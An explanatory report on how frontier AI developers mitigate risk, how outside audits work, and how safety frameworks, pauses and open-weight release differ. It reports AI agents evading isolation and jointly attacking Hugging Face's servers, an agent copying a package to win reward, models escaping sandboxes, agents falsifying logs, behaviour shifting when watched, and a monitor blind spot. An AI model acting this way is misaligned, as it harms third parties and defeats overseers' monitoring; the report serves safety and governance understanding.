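# Why AI developers disagree over risk mitigations, and why audits conflict with their commercial interests

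## What developers do to limit AI risk, and what an audit checks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best known. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of such systems into four kinds. People may deliberately misuse a model, for instance to attack computer networks. A model may behave in ways nobody intended. Thieves may steal the model or its users' data. Wide use may also have social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

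A mitigation is a measure meant to make harm from an AI model less likely or less severe. Developers use many mitigations because each covers only part of the problem. Encrypting a model's files, for example, does nothing about a customer who asks the model for help with a weapon. Developers disagree about which mitigations are necessary and about who, besides the developer, should confirm that they work.

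### Inside the company

The earliest mitigation is training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests and keep to its task. Researchers call success at this "alignment". Much of the further training uses rewards. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever scored well, which can include successful cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package, obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI says it is now placing stricter alignment requirements on its models from training onwards.

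Developers then test for dangerous capabilities. One current test is ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each, the model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. The tasks are hard, and some may have no solution. Before July 2026, there were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI uses results like these to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Most large developers publish a policy, called a safety framework, that links capabilities to mitigations.

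This kind of test creates its own hazard because testers switch off some of the protections in customers' versions to find out the most a model can do. They then rely on containment and monitoring. Containment means running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what code the agent can run and whether its actions can reach the outside world. For example, OpenAI barred its most advanced models from the internet before it resumed training them in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Monitoring means that software, often another AI model, reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before its answer) and flags anything suspicious.

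In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on several models with reduced safeguards. It had set up the agents so that they could not reach one another or the internet, but they got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. No person had told them to attack. OpenAI first explained the attack as a search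 for the test's solutions, but METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call had decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

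Securing a model's weights is separate from containing what the model does. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model without the filters the developer put around it. OpenAI (2026) reported that after the breach it deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible and cut off its own researchers' access to it.

### At release and after

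A developer can limit who gets a model, or which of its abilities they get. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program lets security teams apply to use the company's models for defence. Hugging Face joined after the breach. The reasoning for such programs is that hacking skill helps defenders as well as attackers, so withholding it from everyone also leaves defenders worse off.

For models offered to the general public, developers rely on safeguards, which are mitigations built around a model in use. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests and running classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI runs classifiers on its public products to keep models from pursuing high-risk hacking, but it left them off for the July evaluation to measure the models' full ability. The safeguards on the public products therefore gave no protection against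 the version inside the company.

A developer can pause training if other measures are not enough. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Pausing has the most obvious drawback of any mitigation, because rivals may continue in the meantime.

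Finally, developers publish reports. A new model usually comes with a system card, which describes the model and summarises the results of safety tests. Companies also report on particular events, as OpenAI did in August with its technical account of the breach. Publication lets customers, researchers and governments react to what a company has found, though it doesn't prevent harm directly. They can do more when the reports are detailed, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that system cards can give little detail about how the developer reached its results.

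### What counts as an audit

Every measure so far leaves the public relying on the developer's own account. In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's models, practices or safety claims. This party is the auditor, although companies more often say "evaluator" or "assessor".

Brundage and colleagues define auditing in terms of verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific statement is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit may involve both, and it needs deep access to non-public information. Probing a public chatbot can be useful, but it counts as assessment rather than auditing. Testing public products could not have examined the model that drove the July breach, for example, because OpenAI never meant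 to release it.

Before July 2026, outside checks were mostly short tests of new models shortly before release. The breach made them central to the debate. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, too, had hacked real systems during tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down on 12 September. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" the same month, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In this arrangement, called embedded evaluation, the auditor's staff work inside the developer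 on its equipment and systems. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

"Is this developer safe?" is too broad a question for any of them. In practice an audit examines one or more of four things.

- **A model.** In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. OpenAI supplied the final version, a second version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought.
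- **A safeguard.** METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, reviewed the monitoring of agents inside OpenAI. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitor's sight. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.
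- **A company practice.** Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, will examine how OpenAI itself tests for alignment after training and look for gaps, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. Other practices open to audit include information security and the way a company decides whether a model is fit for release.
- **A claim.** Apollo Research will test four statements about OpenAI's models, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces. They concern subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

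These objects overlap (Apollo's last claim is partly about a safeguard), but a good result on one can hide a failure in another. The monitoring tool behind the alert of 27 June worked, and an auditor who had examined only that tool might well have approved it. The failure was in the practice of deciding when an alert should stop a test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who tests one component in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion about the risk from the whole organisation.

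Outside reviewers can sometimes check a claim without repeating the developer's work. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run), it wanted to test whether a malicious user could retrain the model into something dangerous. Few organisations outside the large companies can run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it, and outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results and recommended changes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), their comments altered the final procedure. This kind of review takes fewer resources than a full replication, but the reviewers still have to trust that the developer ran the experiment as described.

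### What the auditor can see

Auditors can have two basic kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, they see only its inputs and outputs, much as a paying customer does. With white-box access, they also see its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. If a model refuses a thousand dangerous requests in a row, a black-box auditor can record the refusals and try more requests. A white-box auditor can also look for signs of what produces the refusals and whether the same internal process would operate outside the test. This provides more evidence but not certainty, because current methods for reading activations are far from complete.

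Much actual access lies between black-box and white-box. OpenAI has given some outside testers "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, including harmful ones. Testers can then measure everything the model is able to do, including what the public version would refuse. OpenAI has shown other testers the chain of thought. Neither kind of access includes the weights or activations. Goodfire's assignment is closer to white-box access, because its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training runs.

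Both terms describe access to a model, but an audit of a company practice also requires records and conversations with employees. An auditor can't learn from a model's activations why the staff on call let an evaluation continue. OpenAI's description of its embedded program accordingly lists source code, training data, technical documentation and discussions with researchers alongside the models.

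### Measures that outsiders can check

Some mitigations are much easier to audit than others. An audit-friendly measure is one that makes a model or company easier for outsiders to check, such as keeping logs, preserving readable reasoning or giving them deep access. It may not make the model safer on its own.

Readable reasoning is the clearest example. OpenAI gave outside groups the chain of thought for its GPT-5 evaluations so they could spot sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance on a test) and other deception that might not show up anywhere else. In the breach investigation, which was a harder test, METR's team used about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought to trace how agents came to join the attack even after reasoning that it lay outside their task. A log of commands alone would have shown what the agents did but little about why. However, in roughly 7% of the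 transcripts the team evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the log on a small scale.

Training a model to behave as intended may be the most valuable mitigation, since a model with no tendency to break out of its sandbox would be safe even in a flawed one. But outsiders can judge the result mainly by watching the model's behaviour, and a model may behave differently when it is watched. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the person seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that in newer models "that's actually no longer visible".

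This does not show that alignment training fails. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal, which he called "really good news". He also said it was very difficult to learn much from test results about how models behave outside the tested settings. A developer may therefore have trained its model well but have little evidence to prove it to an auditor.

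## How developers differ over which mitigations to use

Frontier developers choose from much the same mitigations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve planned safeguards for models in use, and eleven planned to protect model weights from theft. They differed more over when to act. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer must strengthen its mitigations. Eight named conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

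Many developers believe each company should set its own thresholds and safeguards. Some now argue that developers should slow down together, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Supporters of open-weight release think AI becomes safer when anyone can inspect a model. A company can hold more than one of these views. OpenAI, for instance, has its own safety framework, has called for shared limits and has released an open-weight model.

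### Each developer sets its own thresholds

METR proposed in 2023 that developers write safety frameworks, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. Nobody knew in 2023 which protections a 2026 model would need, so developers made conditional promises in their frameworks. They described the capabilities that would worry them, and promised to test for those capabilities and strengthen protections if a model reached them.

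The best argument for letting each developer choose its own mitigations is that the science changes too quickly for fixed rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets Google's AI laboratory wait until a model reaches a dangerous level before choosing specific mitigations, so that it can take account of the threats at that time. There is also some evidence that self-imposed rules change what companies do. Anthropic (2026) reported that its framework had pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and that it had activated the resulting protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the classifiers and the laws do exist.

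The three leading developers' current frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's April 2026 document. They have the same basic structure but differ in which risks they cover and what a developer must do about them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
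| **What triggers action** | A model reaches one of four capability or usage thresholds | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | A model nears or reaches a "Tracked" or "Critical" capability level |
| **What follows** | Planned mitigations and a public report on the remaining risk; a required delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | Mitigations, then a judgment on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
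| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and under board oversight | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria: the path to harm must be plausible, the capability behind it must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracked persuasion under this voluntary framework until April 2025, when, Fortune (2025) reported, it moved the problem to its terms of service and its monitoring of how people use its models. Google DeepMind still sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI addressed a subject closely related to persuasion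 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that, OpenAI (2026) explained, shows how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the previous version covered. The first Critical rating OpenAI gave one of its models was for cybersecurity.

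All three companies worry about AI that automates AI research, because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's Critical threshold is either an AI researcher better than any human or a speed-up, sustained for several months, that delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable because their baselines differ, but a doubling would probably come well before a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI promises a stricter response once its threshold is reached. It would halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic promises extensive logging, alignment tests and a report open to outside review.

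Google DeepMind places fewer conditions on models that stay inside the company. When a model becomes capable enough to help with weapons or cyberattacks, the company must protect the model's weights, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before an external release. Its separate rules for models that can automate research or act stealthily also cover high-risk internal use. A model that never leaves the company, like the one mainly responsible for the July breach, would not need the safeguards against misuse, though the other rules might apply. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model that reaches its High level of cyberattack capability.

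The main objection to company-set thresholds is that the developer who profits from a release also writes the standard, runs the tests and judges the results. OpenAI's handling of Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, is an example. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August the company paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was at the Critical level. The company released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

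A test result stopped work on a valuable product, so the framework arguably worked. But OpenAI had not defined in advance what would count as adequate protection at the Critical level. It decided this in the 27 days between the pause and the release, while the product was on hold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identified this weakness when the framework came out. It praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, which it says makes the framework a weak commitment. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that date largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

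The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar complaint about Google DeepMind. It welcomes the new Tracked levels, which catch significant risks before they reach the Critical level, but says that the governance section is thin and that the whole framework depends on internal judgment. Google DeepMind concedes part of this, noting that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

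### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's framework used to contain a stronger promise. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptably low. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

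Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with two lists. The first contains the mitigations Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its rivals do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. The lists can differ widely, as they do for a model that could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that such a team would not become significantly more likely to succeed, even by stealing the model's weights. This would probably require security near level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a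 weapon and share what it learns with policymakers.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that meets its threshold for automated research. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and careless, which is arguably the most dangerous case. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, but it is not obliged to do so.

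The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Such uncertain evidence is a weak basis for asking rivals or governments to act.

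It also found that governments had moved slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the protections it expected to need were more than one company could provide alone. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

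Anthropic also argues in the policy itself that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If the careful developers stop, it argues, the careless ones will determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful ones will lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen and said that it was preparing for it.

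Critics mostly accept that competition creates this problem, but they question whether developers' commitments can be trusted. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they had presented it as a firm commitment, unlike vaguer assurances about not advancing AI capabilities. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises.

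*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post accepts that people could easily have mistaken the policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

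The defence is persuasive on the text alone, because the earlier versions did reserve the right to change. But outsiders valued the promise as a guide to what Anthropic would do when stopping became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before then. In return, it added duties that give the public more information about the risk but do not oblige it to stop. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the report must acknowledge significant risks even where rivals' models already pose them. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

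OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause even if competitors do not, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Like Anthropic, some of these companies made the promise depend on what competitors do.

### Slowing down together

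An agreement might let companies stop if competition prevents them from doing so alone. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested an agreed limit on how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year. An international authority would inspect the largest projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

The idea of a pause returned in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that their conditions were demanding, since well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first, and none defined what would start or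 end a pause or who would decide.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter followed in July, and Dario Amodei published his essay in September. He warned that AI could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control it, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

On 30 November both companies made more specific proposals. Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people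 can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

OpenAI's best argument for shared standards is its own experience. In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards. Shared standards would spare careful companies that disadvantage.

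Such a rule needs a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other tests. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ pieces, it is

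$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower number means better prediction. The attraction is that perplexity yields a single number and does not depend on a set of exam questions that models may soon outgrow.

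Perplexity has serious weaknesses as the basis for an agreement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing the technology news site TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki concedes two of them. Laboratories cannot easily compare their figures, partly because the result depends on the text they use and on how each model divides it into pieces. Perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable at difficult tasks while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has published its own figures over time, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also does not say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

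Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the Trump administration opposed the calls to slow down. National rivalry makes agreement harder, since a country that slows down may fear that another will not. OpenAI recognises this pressure and describes the most capable systems as increasingly vital to national security and competitiveness. Although the administration opposes a general slowdown, it has restricted particular models. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security.

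Developers stopped some of their work in 2026, but each acted alone. OpenAI withdrew internal access to a model built for very long tasks after the model got around its sandbox and posted its results publicly on GitHub. The company restored limited access after building new tests and a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

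Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused new model training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach to strengthen monitoring and isolate its test environments. The pause affected reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for models OpenAI meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold longer. OpenAI gave the breach and the early results from Astra as its reasons for urgency in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which preceded the September pause. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

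These pauses weaken the claim that stopping alone would do a company too much competitive harm, since two of the leading developers did so and remained leading developers. However, the pauses lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. They don't show whether a company would accept a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it, which was Anthropic's worry in February. OpenAI also hasn't quantified its "real competitive cost", so outsiders can't tell how much a shared rule would reduce it.

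### Publishing the weights

Supporters of open-weight release disagree that a model is safest when its developer controls it. Outside researchers can study a closed model only as far as the company allows. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can examine the model's internal activations, repeat an experiment or look for a hidden flaw without the company's permission, and the company cannot stop them from publishing what they find. Open weights also make it harder for a few companies to control the most powerful systems.

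Releasing a model's weights gives every researcher the white-box access that auditors of closed models have to negotiate for, which is a strong argument for release. But this access covers only the model, not the practices of the company that built it.

The main objection is that publication also lets anyone remove the safeguards. Users who run the model on their own computers can leave out the classifiers. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this with further training, a risk OpenAI tested for before it released gpt-oss.

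A developer also cannot recall a model once its weights are public. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the research model behind the July breach because it held the only copies, and Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because customers reached it through Anthropic's servers. Neither step would remove copies that people had already downloaded. Anthropic counts the theft and modification of weights among the ways a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, and an open release lets anyone obtain and modify the weights without stealing them.

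Some developers of closed models accept openness within limits. OpenAI argued in 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Google DeepMind goes further in that it may accept weaker security even for a model that has reached a dangerous capability level, if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The dispute is therefore largely about which models are too dangerous to publish and who should decide.

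The developers best known for publishing weights include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France. The chipmaker Nvidia also publishes models. All of them have commercial reasons to do so. Alibaba's cloud business can rent customers the computers to run its models, and Nvidia sells the chips inside such computers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral compete with richer American companies, and free downloads can bring them users who may later pay for a hosted service or support. These companies would therefore have reason to publish even if the safety argument failed, though their commercial motives don't make that argument wrong.

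A company can also publish weights without accepting the safety argument for doing so. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had no published safety framework, and that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. This leaves a gap in the case for inspection, because outside researchers may find a dangerous capability in a model whose developer has no published framework for responding to it.

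Open releases also affect the developers of closed models. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. A single weakly protected open model could therefore lead a more careful company to lower its own standard.

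### How the Future of Life Institute graded the companies

The institute's July 2026 index compares nine of these companies. It covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how a company plans to keep control of highly advanced AI), governance, and information sharing. Staff gathered public documents, research papers and test results up to 3 June. They also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

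| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Previous grade (winter 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

Anthropic came first in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment, where the institute credited its broad tests and its work with outside testers. Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry, with no grade above D+. The reviewers doubted that reading a model's reasoning or studying its internal workings would be enough, arguing that "detection is not prevention". They also criticised the retreat from promises to pause, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0.

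The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it scored 0.02 points below the 2.3 boundary, and xAI failed by 0.05 points. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of sharply different opinions.

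Some of the indicators also reward agreement with the institute. A company's grade for information sharing depends partly on whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. A developer could decline both and still run a careful safety programme. No indicator specifically rewards publishing a model's weights, although one covers support for outside safety research. Another is whether a company protects its safeguards from further training, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. Supporters of open release could fairly object that the index measures the dangers of their approach more directly than its benefits.

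A more serious problem is that the experts relied on what companies publish or choose to report. This favours companies that document their policies well and cannot show how those policies work under pressure. OpenAI's leading grade in risk assessment was based on evidence gathered up to 3 June. On 27 June, OpenAI staff decided not to stop an evaluation after a monitoring alert, and in July its agents attacked Hugging Face.

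## Why developers have not agreed on a common standard

Experts largely agree on which mitigations AI developers should use, at least when asked in general terms. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023, a few months before Anthropic published the first safety framework. The researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied, about half of them from the companies. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. For outside audits of models, 98% agreed.

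Support was weakest for some practices that involve rivals. The lowest average score, 0.4, was for the statement that companies should notify one another before releasing a powerful model. About 15% of respondents disagreed that companies should scrutinise each other's work, and 16% disagreed that they should avoid releasing a model far more capable than any existing one. This reluctance did not come mainly from the companies, whose staff rated mutual scrutiny higher than academics did, although the groups were too small to conclude much from the difference.

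*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a second survey, in which 76 of the 303 experts approached rated the effectiveness of 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that outside audits before release would be effective. Almost two-thirds included such audits among the ten measures they would combine. No more than 9% called any given measure technically infeasible. Only about six of the 76 worked in industry.

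Neither survey covered the details that a common standard would have to specify. The 2023 survey took respondents a median of 11 minutes and did not require them to say when a company should adopt a practice, so someone who wanted audits immediately and someone who wanted them only for far more capable models could both agree with the same statement. The researchers suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement.

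Uuk and colleagues told survey respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised them. Under those assumptions, no company has to bear the cost of acting alone or wonder whether its rivals are complying. The survey also left out what the measures would cost. Choosing ten measures gives some idea of priorities, but it doesn't show which measure should come first or what test result should trigger it.

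### Which dangers count

Developers worry about different risks. Most of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared covered cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta's covered only those. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, concentrated on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and Nvidia listed large-scale discrimination alongside weapons. Insecure code can harm a customer right away, while a biological attack is much less likely but would be much worse. Both concerns are reasonable, but developers with different priorities would spend their testing budgets on different things.

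Even when developers name the same danger, they measure it against different baselines. For its High threshold on biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework used a world without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. The choice matters because a model can improve greatly on the tools of 2021 but only slightly on the models of 2023. The thresholds also describe different users and weapons, so developers could not reach a common one just by agreeing on a baseline.

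The thresholds keep changing too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and in the fourth it revised its three-month-old threshold for novel weapons. Frequent revision may be sensible when the science changes quickly, but it gives rivals no settled text to adopt.

### Tests that cannot settle the argument

Good tests would narrow some of these differences by letting companies that disagree about a danger measure whether a model poses it. Current tests often can't settle that question. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. A more cautious company could have reached the opposite decision from the same evidence.

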